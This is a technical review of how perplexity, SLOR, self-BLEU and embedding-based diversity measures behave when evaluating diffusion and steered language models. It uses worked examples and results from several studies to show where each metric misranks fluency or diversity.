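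Current papers average perplexity in different ways. Many of them concern diffusion language models, which revise a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. Because the probabilities these models assign to texts are hard to compute, researchers usually score the outputs with GPT-2 large, the scoring model that Wang and colleagues tested. *Open CDLM* divides the total loss by the total number of tokens, and *RangeSWA* (2026) also weights by tokens. Franca and Tong average the loss over texts and then take the exponential, while *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the perplexities themselves. The latter paper also does not score the first token, which has no context. This makes almost no difference in a 1,024-token text, but in a nine-word sentence the first token is about a tenth of the text and usually one of the hardest to predict.

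Matching texts for length would remove one source of distortion. Cedro and Martens did this in effect by shuffling the sentences of an explanation, which leaves its length and vocabulary unchanged. Perplexity rose from 15.1 to 22.9 for the connected prose and from 4.65 to 6.49 for the list. Across six datasets, the average rise was between 6% and 35%, depending on the system that wrote the explanations. Perplexity therefore depends partly on whether sentences follow on from one another. Length matching would not correct for repetition, since the shuffled list still had far lower perplexity than the unshuffled prose.

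### Human text is not the most probable text

If lower perplexity is better, then the best text is the most predictable. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues tested this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) by having GPT-2 large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They varied the rule for picking tokens, generated 5,000 passages, and scored them with the same model.

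| Source of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search: keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable | 1.48 |
| Greedy: always takes the most probable token | 1.50 |
| Nucleus sampling: draws from the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling: draws from all tokens according to their probabilities | 22.73 |
| Human writers | 12.38 |

The texts with the lowest perplexity were very poor. About 74% of the greedy outputs ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.3% of the human texts. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs, so repetition becomes less likely to stop the longer it continues. Pure sampling erred in the other direction, and its text drifted into nonsense. They concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human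 text, and that a lower perplexity is not an improvement.

Their conjectured explanation is that people avoid stating the obvious. A word the reader could have guessed conveys little, so writers keep choosing less probable, more informative words. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* plots the probability GPT-2 assigns to each token in a passage from a Harry Potter novel, and the values rise and fall with no regular pattern. The thesis also compares taking "the yacht to school" with taking "the bus to school". The yacht version has higher perplexity, though it probably makes the better story.

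Required words can have the same effect as the yacht. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored several continuations with a newer model, OLMo2-13B. A well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way, to describe a sound, had the highest perplexity. A string of repetitions and a correct but very simple text had the two lowest. A system that has to fit an unlikely word into a short sentence may therefore have higher perplexity, however well it writes.

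### Tests with newer models

Holtzman and colleagues used the same model to generate and score text, which could make machine text look more predictable than it would to an independent model. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) later used an unrelated model, Qwen3-8B, to score human passages and passages generated by Llama-2. The human passages had higher mean perplexity in all 12 collections. The gap was small in one encyclopedia collection (10.6 against 9.6) and large in a finance collection (31.1 against 17.8).

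The difference persists with much stronger models, although its size varies. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used the smallest version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of personal narratives before and after three recent models rewrote them. The originals averaged 22.8, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The low score for GPT-5.4 shows that its prose was more predictable to GPT-2, which does not necessarily make it more fluent.

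Machine text is sometimes less predictable than human text. Franca and Tong report a perplexity of 17.1 for human web text under GPT-2 large, 35.3 for a standard token-by-token model and up to 110.5 for diffusion models. When a system scores well above the human value, a drop in perplexity may well reflect real progress, because weaker systems make errors that people do not. Once the score is near the human value, a further drop is ambiguous.

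Franca and Tong then built generators that score well without any ability to write. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a corpus, in order of frequency, until it has 1,024 tokens. It always produces the same text, which begins ", the. to of and a in that". The text's perplexity is 19.6, better than almost every trained model they tested. Shorter lists, which repeat more often within a text, scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far below human writing.

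A common safeguard is to report a measure of vocabulary alongside perplexity. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), researchers adopted unigram entropy, which is high when a text spreads its tokens evenly over many different ones, because repetitive texts were reaching competitive perplexities. Unigram entropy detects a text that loops over a few words, but it does not detect the problem with the 400-token list, which scores 5.93 against 5.48 for human text. The list's self-BLEU is the worst possible because all its outputs are identical. *Open CDLM* proves more generally that, for any generator whose texts all have the same length, another generator that produces at most three of those texts can match its perplexity and average unigram entropy exactly.

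Perplexity also agrees only weakly with readers' opinions in direct comparisons. Tutone and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 115 volunteers to rate the stories on eleven qualities, including fluency. Stories with lower perplexity tended to get slightly better ratings, but the strongest rank correlation was only −0.23, for how well the story achieved its aim. The ratings themselves may partly explain the weak correlations. Each story had about two raters on average, and 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in translation, so some may have judged different wording from the text that Llama-3-8B scored.

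## Does perplexity rank steered models by fluency?

Researchers often report perplexity to show that steering has not damaged a model's writing. But following an instruction to include certain words can raise perplexity, because the scoring model may assign those words low probabilities. Suppose a nine-token sentence has a perplexity of 30, and a required word with a probability of 0.0001 replaces a word with a probability of 0.1. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, perplexity rises by a factor of 2.15, the ninth root of 1,000, to about 65. In a 90-token text with the same initial perplexity, the substitution would raise it only to about 32. Four such substitutions in the nine-token sentence would raise it to about 646, even though the sentence could still be well formed, and a system that left the required words out would get a better score.

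### A large test on steered text

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* compared perplexity with fluency scores for texts steered by prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering, which alters a model's internal numerical state while it generates text. The researchers steered four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, towards 60 concepts such as "carrot", "liver" and "golf", using both a base version of each model and one trained to follow instructions. For every combination of concept, model and method, they collected 1,000 continuations of generic prompts like "Describe a sound". An LLM judge, OLMo2-32B, scored the texts from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they incorporated the concept. The researchers computed perplexity with the smaller OLMo2-13B.

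When activation steering got a base model to write about the target concept, fluency dropped sharply, partly because the model repeated itself. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent but mostly ignored the steering. Prompting and fine-tuning did better on both concept and fluency, but they were less effective than activation steering at reducing toxic language in a separate test.

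Perplexity did not reflect these differences in fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method (counting no steering as a method), its rank correlation with the judge's fluency scores was 0. A few of the study's examples show how this can happen:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
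| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The question scores so high partly because "carrot" is unexpected after "the sound of the" and partly because the text is so short.

Perplexity can carry information about fluency even when the correlation between them is 0. If loops and simple, correct sentences both have low perplexity, while errors and original phrasing both have high perplexity, the relationships can cancel out. The mix of models may also have hidden a more conventional relationship among the base models. Instruction-tuned models had higher perplexity, which the researchers attribute to shorter texts with richer vocabulary, but their fluency scores were close to the maximum.

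A software judge assigned the fluency scores. To check them, the researchers scored about 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which system had written each one. Their fluency scores matched the judge's in 85% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62.

Among the metrics that take little compute, the type-token ratio best predicted the judge's fluency scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Some of the agreement is built in, because the judge's instructions gave repetition as an example of text that deserves a 0. The ratio is also a poor guide to grammar. In the running example, the bare list "Dog run ball park" scores 1, while the good sentence "A dog runs after a ball in the park" scores only 0.89 because "a" appears twice. The researchers doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage than repetition.

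### SLOR corrects for rare words

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) compares a text's probability under a language model with the probability it would have if each token depended only on how common it is. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, proposed it as a fluency measure for generated text, drawing on earlier work in linguistics. For a text S of |S| tokens:

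SLOR(S) = (ln P_model(S) − ln P_unigram(S)) / |S|

P_unigram(S) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without any context. A higher SLOR is better. Kann and colleagues give the example of "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which are equally fluent although "Tuvalu" is much rarer.

Suppose the first five words contribute −12 to the log-probability under the model and −30 to the unigram log-probability. The following invented probabilities for the last word then give these scores:

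| Last word | Probability in context | Probability without context | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 15.9 | 3.77 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 34.3 | 3.77 |
| run | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 50.3 | 2.35 |

Both country names are 100 times more probable here than without context, so SLOR scores them the same, while perplexity is more than twice as high for "Tuvalu". SLOR still penalises "run", a common word that does not fit.

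SLOR solves only part of the problem with required words. Kann and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing words that are rare in general. SLOR doesn't adjust for words that are unlikely at a particular point in a sentence, as "carrot" mainly is in the question about its sound. A system that must put *router* or *torpedo* into a text on an unrelated subject faces both difficulties.

Like perplexity, SLOR can score repetitive text too favorably. As a loop continues, ln P_model hardly changes, so each repeat of a word with a unigram probability of 0.000001 adds about 13.8 to the numerator, far more than the words in the example contribute. A loop of rare words could therefore have a very high SLOR.

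### Two rankings of the same systems

Lorandi and Belz calculated both measures for their twelve systems, using GPT-2 XL and BLOOM 1B7 as scoring models. Their results for keyword control are:

| System | Perplexity | Rank | SLOR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2 70B, instruction only | 455 | 1 | 13.17 | 1 |
| C BART | 694 | 2 | 9.75 | 5 |
| BOLT | 1,298 | 3 | 9.07 | 6 |
| Falcon 40B, with examples | 3,181 | 4 | 11.82 | 2 |
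| LLaMa2 70B, with examples | 3,242 | 5 | 11.29 | 4 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 7,487 | 6 | 11.60 | 3 |

Perplexity and fluency scores rank the same model first but otherwise agree little. Lorandi and Belz report a rank correlation of 0.09 for keywords and 0.39 for sentiment, with perplexity reversed so that a positive value means agreement. Both figures count each prompted model three times, once with an instruction only, once with examples, and once as the average of the two. Without the averages, the correlation stays at 0.09 for keywords but rises to 0.55 for sentiment.

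Leaving out the prompted models raises the sentiment correlation to 0.97. Seven systems remain, and perplexity and fluency rank them the same way except for two adjacent systems, which are swapped. For keywords, only C BART and BOLT remain. The correlation is 1, but with two systems it can only be 1 or −1, so it isn't evidence that perplexity ranks models by fluency.

Neither ranking reflects how many keywords a system used, and LLaMa2 with only an instruction included all four far less often than C BART. Some of LLaMa2's advantage may come from leaving out words that would have raised its perplexity. BOLT's results also suggest that requiring keywords worsens the scores. BOLT had the best perplexity (17) and the best SLOR of any system on the sentiment test, but on the keyword test its perplexity was 1,298 and its SLOR was the worst. However, the two tests used different settings and openings,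 and nobody rated the texts, so it is unclear how much worse BOLT's keyword texts read.

### Falcon's perplexities in the thousands

Falcon's mean perplexity was between 1,678 and 12,328 in every test, while LLaMa2's was as low as 25. Perplexity tends to be high for short texts, so Falcon's may be high because its outputs were short or cut off.

Cutting texts off at the length limit can't be the main reason. Falcon and LLaMa2 had the same limit of 100 tokens. DExperts and DisCup had a limit of only 20, yet their perplexities for sentiment were 65 and 118.

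A few extremely short replies are a more plausible explanation for Falcon's high mean perplexity. For sentiment, with only an instruction, Falcon's mean perplexity was 1,911 and LLaMa2's was 47, but their SLOR scores were close, at 12.66 and 12.93. Suppose 99 of every 100 Falcon texts had a perplexity of 47 and the other had 186,000, which a one-word reply could reach. The mean would be about 1,900, but the average loss, the part of SLOR that comes from the scoring model, would rise by less than 0.1.

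Lorandi and Belz credit SLOR's unigram correction with removing the bias against fluent but unlikely text. But much of the improvement may come from averaging logarithms instead of perplexities. They do not report output lengths or median perplexities, so the cause remains unknown. Anybody could check using the generated texts, which they have published.

### Does SLOR agree with people?

Two measures built on the same model's probabilities can agree with each other and still disagree with readers. Kann and colleagues tested SLOR against human ratings of 2,955 outputs from four systems that shorten sentences or short paragraphs. Three to five people had rated each output's fluency from 1 to 3. The measures had the following Pearson correlations with the ratings, ignoring the sign (a Pearson correlation shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line):

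| Measure | Correlation with fluency ratings |
|---|---|
| SLOR | 0.454 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.403 |
| Perplexity | 0.325 |

SLOR did best, slightly outperforming ROUGE-L (0.429), which compares an output with several human-written versions. Perplexity and average log-probability rank individual texts in the same order, so the difference between their results (0.325 and 0.403) comes only from the scale. That difference accounts for about 60% of SLOR's lead over perplexity, and the correction for rare words accounts for the rest.

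The correlations were lower when Kann and colleagues looked at one system at a time. SLOR's correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.36, and for one system it had no real advantage over average log-probability (0.343 against 0.342). Part of the overall correlation therefore reflects large differences between good and bad systems. The raters also agreed only modestly with each other, which limits how high any correlation could be.

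Later evidence on SLOR is mixed. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR did not perform well with its models, although earlier research had found it the best predictor of how acceptable people find a sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews tests in which BERT and XLNet reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 with human ratings. The best score for those models was PenLP, which, unlike SLOR, does not adjust for word frequency, only for length. BERT and XLNet use the words on both sides of a token, unlike GPT-2, so the result may not apply to the usual scoring models. None of these studies tested sentences with required words, where SLOR's correction ought to matter most.

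The SLOR that Lorandi and Belz used also differs from the one Kann and colleagues tested in its unigram probabilities. Kann and colleagues estimated these from the news articles on which they had trained their language model, while Lorandi and Belz computed them with GPT-2 XL and BLOOM. SLOR can't be higher than the average of −ln P(token), where P(token) is the token's unigram probability, so a score of 13, which several systems exceed, implies a typical unigram probability of at most 2.3 in a million. The average probability across GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens is 20 in a million, and across BLOOM's roughly 250,000 it is 4 in a million. Ordinary text can't consist mostly of tokens rarer than these averages. If Lorandi and Belz applied the formula as printed, their correction probably measured something other than word frequency.

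### Fluency ratings that contradict perplexity

*LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2024) provides one of the few direct comparisons between perplexity and human fluency ratings for steered systems. The models had to match as many as 40 measurable features of a text, such as its numbers of words, clauses and less common words. Elgaar and Amiri measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and had two people rate the fluency of 40 texts from each of four systems on a scale of 1 to 5.

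| System | Perplexity | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 12.0 | 3.73 |
| LingGen | 15.4 | 4.60 |
| PiLM | 17.7 | 3.80 |
| PTG | 21.5 | 4.20 |

BOLT has the best perplexity but the worst rating, while PTG has the worst perplexity and the second-best rating. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.4, so choosing by perplexity would have been worse than choosing at random. Human-written reference texts had a perplexity of 35.4, higher than that of any of the four systems.

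Four systems are too few to establish a general negative relationship. The two raters, who both worked at the researchers' institution, had only fair agreement (kappa = 0.32), so the 0.07 gap between BOLT and PiLM could easily be noise. LingGen's 0.87 lead over BOLT is harder to dismiss. The raters' instructions capped the score at 3 for text with perfect grammar but faulty logic, so the ratings covered more than grammar. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that repetitive or simplistic text may be one reason for such mismatches.

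### Optimising the score used for evaluation

BOLT's perplexity is probably also low because BOLT optimises for something close to it. During generation, BOLT adjusts token probabilities to reduce two losses, one for the controlled property and one for fluency as measured by a language model. Lorandi and Belz ran BOLT with GPT-2 large and scored its output partly with GPT-2 XL, a bigger model from the same family. Low perplexity therefore shows mainly that BOLT achieved what it was optimising. It is weak evidence that readers would find the text fluent, because matching any biases the two models share lowers perplexity without making the text read better.

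Using SLOR does not avoid the problem, because it includes the same log-probability. The problem also affects Lu and colleagues' search method, which used perplexity when choosing its outputs. A method can still score badly on a metric it optimises, as BOLT's keyword results show, and such a score is more informative than a good one.

Using an unrelated scoring model helps, but different models can share the same faults. *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds results from Llama 3.1 8B to those from GPT-2 large, which gives better scores to repetitive text. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) recommends the more capable Gemma 2 9B but acknowledges that it has the same weakness to some extent.

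### A rounding error that improved perplexity

Perplexity can also improve by accident. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, found that a numerical error in how diffusion language models picked tokens explained their apparent lead over models that write token by token.

These models start with a text whose tokens are all hidden and gradually fill them in. To pick a token at random according to its probability, the software adds random noise to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and picks the token with the highest total. An improbable token can have the highest total only if its noise is unusually large. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding limits how large the noise can be, so the software picks improbable tokens less often than it should.

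The effect resembles lowering the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. For example, suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the scoring model assigns the same values. Sampling from these probabilities gives a perplexity of 3.36. Halving the temperature changes the sampling probabilities to about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, which lowers perplexity to 2.57. This drop comes entirely from less varied output, since the model has learned nothing new.

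Using 64-bit numbers corrects the error, and later papers have widely adopted the fix. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) generated new samples from earlier models and reported both the flawed and the corrected perplexities. Its own models beat the other diffusion models on both, so the error did not change the result of every comparison. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) also samples with 64-bit numbers, and *Beyond Masks* (2026) reports unigram entropy as well.

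Correct sampling does not remove the trade-off between low perplexity and variety. In *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), one setting produced perplexities of about 11 but a worse MAUVE score, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. Low variety was the likely cause, as unigram entropy was about 5.2, compared with the 5.48 that Franca and Tong measured for human text.

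*Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the sampling temperature until its texts have about the same entropy as those of the diffusion models before comparing perplexities. A similar adjustment would make comparisons of steered systems fairer. In Lorandi and Belz's study, PPLM and CAT-PAW picked from the 10 most likely tokens at each step, while GeDi picked from 50 and penalized repetition. Their perplexities for topic control were 28, 20 and 112, and some of that gap may come from these settings rather than the steering methods.

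## Does self-BLEU measure diversity?

Self-BLEU reliably detects when a system produces the same text over and over, as Franca and Tong's generator does. Steered systems usually fail in subtler ways, such as describing one scene in ten different wordings, and self-BLEU is much less reliable at detecting these failures.

### From BLEU to self-BLEU

To calculate BLEU, let pₙ be the share of a sentence's n-grams that also occur in a reference, for each length n up to a maximum N. BLEU-N is the geometric mean of these shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

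BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 unless the sentence is shorter than the reference closest to it in length. In that case it is exp(1 − reference length / sentence length), which stops very short sentences from scoring well.

For M outputs y₁ to y_M, Zhu and colleagues average the scores that each output gets against all the others:

self-BLEU-N = (1/M) × Σ BLEU-N(yᵢ, all outputs except yᵢ)

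Self-BLEU is 1 if all the outputs are identical. The scores for two pairs from the running example are given below, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Each count is the number of n-grams in output A ("A dog runs after a ball in the park") that also occur in the other output.

| Pair | Words | Word pairs | Triples | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C ("A ball runs after a dog in the park") | 9 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
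| A and D ("A puppy chases a ball across the park") | 5 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0.37 | 0 |

For A and C, self-BLEU-3 is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 0.286. A and D are the more diverse pair by self-BLEU, even though they describe almost the same event and A and C describe opposite events.

### Required words force some overlap

If every output must contain *dog, runs, ball, park* in those forms, at least four words of any nine-word output will match the others, so p₁ cannot fall below 4/9. Text without required words has no such minimum. The effect is largest in short outputs, and for a 90-word paragraph the minimum is only 4/90.

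Output D avoids some of this overlap by leaving out two required words. If the system had included them and written "A dog runs for a ball across the park", its self-BLEU-2 with A would be 0.62 instead of 0.37. A system can therefore look more diverse by omitting required words, so comparing self-BLEU is fair only between systems with similar coverage. Sentences that people wrote for the same required words make a useful baseline, because they have to share those words too.

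### Settings that change the score

Self-BLEU is lower for longer n-grams because long matches are rarer. In Zhu and colleagues' results for image captions, a model trained only to predict the next word had a self-BLEU-2 of 0.916 and a self-BLEU-5 of 0.408. The n-gram length can also change how systems rank. TextGAN looked slightly more diverse than SeqGAN on self-BLEU-2 (0.942 against 0.950) but much less diverse on self-BLEU-5 (0.746 against 0.489).

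A second choice is how to handle an n-gram length with no matches. A and C have no four-word sequence in common, so p₄ is 0 and the whole product is 0. Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive number, and there are several versions. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) uses "method 1" from the Python library NLTK, which by default replaces a count of zero with 0.1. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) adds one to the counts for n-grams of two to four words. The self-BLEU-4 of A and C would be 0 without smoothing, 0.24 with the first version and 0.45 with the second.

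Self-BLEU also tends to be higher for larger sets of outputs, because extra references can add matches but never remove them. If a third output, "A dog runs to the park after a ball", is added to A and C, seven of A's eight word pairs and four of its seven triples occur somewhere in the other outputs, and A's BLEU-3 rises from 0.60 to 0.79. Averaging over pairs of outputs avoids this problem and gives A a score of 0.57.

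Researchers use the name self-BLEU both for averaging BLEU over pairs of texts and for comparing each text with all the others together. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* averages over pairs, and draws samples of model outputs the same size as the human-written set. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes self-BLEU as average pairwise BLEU, but its formula compares each of ten outputs with the other nine together. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019), Budhkar, Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not tell how many sentences Zhu and colleagues had used, so they compared each of 1,000 sentences with the other 999.

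When a task requires certain words, researchers must also decide whether to compare outputs for one input or across inputs. Comparing several sentences written for one concept set shows whether the system can offer alternatives, while pooling sentences from different concept sets shows whether it reuses the same phrasing everywhere. A system that always gives the same answer to a given concept set would have a self-BLEU of 1 on the first test but could do well on the second, because different concept sets can lead to different sentences.

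*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares outputs within one dialogue context but deletes duplicates first. If nine of ten outputs are A and the tenth is D, self-BLEU-2 is 0.94 with the duplicates and 0.37 without them. Deleting duplicates hides the repetition that Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect.

With longer texts, self-BLEU can depend on where the software cuts them. *Richness Is Not Evenness* trained models repeatedly on their own output and compared the ninth generation with the original. When the texts were cut at line breaks, self-BLEU changed by less than 0.024 in one setting, with no consistent direction across five runs. When the same texts were cut into blocks of 50 tokens, self-BLEU fell in all five runs. Other measures showed that the ninth-generation texts drew on fewer different items but used them more evenly.

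Some papers report one minus self-BLEU, so that a higher score means more diverse outputs. *Structure Liberates* (2026) does this for sets of five outputs. A reader who misses the change will mistake more diverse outputs for less diverse ones.

### A fault in the original code

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, decided against using self-BLEU after finding a bug in Zhu and colleagues' official code. The code saved a set of generated sentences as references the first time it ran and reused them in every later evaluation, so it compared new outputs with old ones. A generator that later collapsed into a single sentence could therefore get a good score if that sentence had little in common with its early outputs.

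Zhou and colleagues' account of the fault is credible because they name the variables responsible and note that the public review of another paper discussed the same problem. Their repair is less convincing. With the repaired code, self-BLEU was 1 for every model at every n-gram length from 2 to 5. This is implausible unless the outputs were almost all copies, because every five-word sequence in every sentence would have to occur in another sentence. The repaired program probably left each sentence among its own references, which guarantees a perfect match.

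Results from other programs support this explanation. Budhkar and colleagues obtained a self-BLEU-2 of 0.66 and a self-BLEU-3 of 0.35 for generated lines of Chinese poetry. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) used their own BLEU program in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*. Human-written image captions scored 0.864 on self-BLEU-2 and 0.329 on self-BLEU-5 in that paper.

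The original fault affects repeated evaluations within one run, such as scores tracked during training. A single evaluation in a fresh run should be sound. Older papers that used this code seldom make clear which kind of evaluation they used, so small differences in their self-BLEU scores are not very reliable. This may include the scores for TextGAN and SeqGAN.

### Errors can look like diversity

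Montahaei and colleagues also scored captions from a model trained only to predict the next word. These captions had lower self-BLEU than the human captions at every n-gram length, for example 0.268 against 0.329 on self-BLEU-5. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the model's captions were more diverse than the human ones.

Mistakes are a likely reason. A model of the same kind in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote "a jet airplane flies flying through front from an airplane". Few other captions will contain "flies flying through", so errors like this reduce overlap. As with perplexity, the score for human text is a better target than the lowest possible score.

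### Distinct-n, the Vendi score and other alternatives

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Outputs A and C have 10 different word pairs out of 16, so their distinct-2 is 0.63. A and D have 13 out of 15, or 0.87, so distinct-n gives the same wrong result as self-BLEU. Distinct-n also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common word pairs recur. *Beyond Surface Alignment* therefore also reports a version adjusted for text length and vocabulary size.

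*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the compression ratio, which measures how much a compression program can shrink the outputs, since repetitive text shrinks more. Self-BLEU was only weakly correlated with this ratio, so the paper suggests reporting both. It also warns that such scores are not comparable when text lengths differ, and cuts all texts to the length of the shortest as a rough remedy.

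Embedding-based measures are meant to compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The simplest measure, mean cosine distance, is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. Chamfer distance averages the distance from each output to its nearest neighbour.

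The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different outputs a set contains. The software puts the similarities of all pairs in a matrix, divides it by the number of outputs, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ, which sum to 1:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the outputs have nothing in common, 1.22 if their similarity is 0.9, and 1 if they are identical. These scores use the formula above, which has an order, q, of 1. The order determines how much weight small eigenvalues get. At a similarity of 0.9, an order of 0.5 gives 1.44 and an infinite order gives 1.05, so papers need to report the order too.

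Papers often report several of these measures together. For example, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 16 outputs per input and reports mean cosine distance, the Vendi score, a word-overlap measure, and a measure of whether outputs have conflicting implications.

### Twelve measures tested on CommonGen

The most direct evidence on how self-BLEU behaves when sentences must include required words comes from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025; not the Zhang who led the GeLaTo paper). The paper opens with two sets of sentences for the words *walk, dog, take, park, couple*. One set includes a couple who leave their dog at home, while the other rephrases a single scene four times. The second set scored as more diverse on self-BLEU-3.

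To test this on a large scale, they had GPT-4-turbo, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B write four sentences for each of the 1,497 concept sets in the CommonGen test data. They then made six altered versions of each set of sentences. Three replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others, which should reduce diversity. The other three were deliberately bad: one contained grammatical but nonsensical sentences, one had its nouns and pronouns shuffled, and one had all its words shuffled.

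GPT-4o scored the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged five scores per set. They used scores because GPT-4o chose the second set 87% of the time when asked directly which of two was more diverse. Each pair contained either two good sets or two bad sets, and the researchers kept only pairs whose average scores differed by at least 0.5. That left between 1,414 and 1,916 pairs per generator.

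A measure's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it favours the same set as GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | GPT-4-turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 48.4 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
| Vendi score from n-grams, order 0.5 | 49.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 61.7 |
| Entropy-2 (how evenly word pairs are spread) | 62.9 | 74.0 | 62.5 |
| Mean cosine distance | 76.9 | 80.0 | 71.9 |
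| Chamfer distance | 80.6 | 78.9 | 71.9 |
| Vendi score from embeddings, order 0.5 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 73.2 |

The other five measures were self-BLEU-4 and Vendi scores of other orders, and each came within five points of the related measure in the table. The 95% margins of error were about 1.8 to 2.6 points, so the advantage of embeddings over self-BLEU is not due to chance.

Self-BLEU's overall accuracy hides a sharp split between good and bad sentences:

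| Generator | Self-BLEU-3, good | Self-BLEU-3, bad | Embedding Vendi, good | Embedding Vendi, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 73.5 | 27.6 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4 | 35.3 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 39.8 | 76.9 | 69.8 |

On good sentences, self-BLEU-3 was clearly better than guessing, beat distinct-4 for all three generators, and trailed the Vendi score by 4 to 10 points. On bad sentences, it usually scored the wrong set as more diverse. Its overall accuracy of 48.4% for GPT-4-turbo is a weighted average of 73.5% on good pairs and 27.6% on bad ones, which implies that about 45% of the pairs were good. If 90% had been good, self-BLEU-3 would have reached about 69%. The near-chance result therefore depends heavily on how many bad sentences the researchers included.

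### How the measures reacted to paraphrases and nonsense

Zhang and colleagues also published average scores for the GPT-4-turbo sets. They report self-BLEU as one minus the usual value, so higher means more diverse in every column here:

| Version of the set | One minus self-BLEU-3 (%) | Mean cosine distance (×100) | Chamfer distance (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| Two sentences, each with one paraphrase | 64.2 | 20.0 | 3.1 |
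| One sentence with two paraphrases, plus another sentence | 63.3 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Nonsense | 81.0 | 42.0 | 35.2 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 89.1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| All words shuffled | 96.8 | 27.6 | 21.3 |

Average self-BLEU scores did change with paraphrasing, but scores for individual sets overlapped considerably, and Chamfer distance separated original from paraphrased sets more cleanly. Part of that advantage comes from the researchers' choice to use the version in which every sentence has a paraphrase, so each nearest neighbour is very close. Chamfer distance rose again in the next row, where one sentence has no paraphrase, although that set contains more paraphrasing overall.

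Shuffling all the words raised the self-BLEU-based diversity score to nearly 97%, because it broke up almost every shared three-word sequence. A scrambled sentence such as "catches I dog frisbee it throw the the after" therefore counts as diverse under self-BLEU. Shuffling hardly changed the embedding measures.

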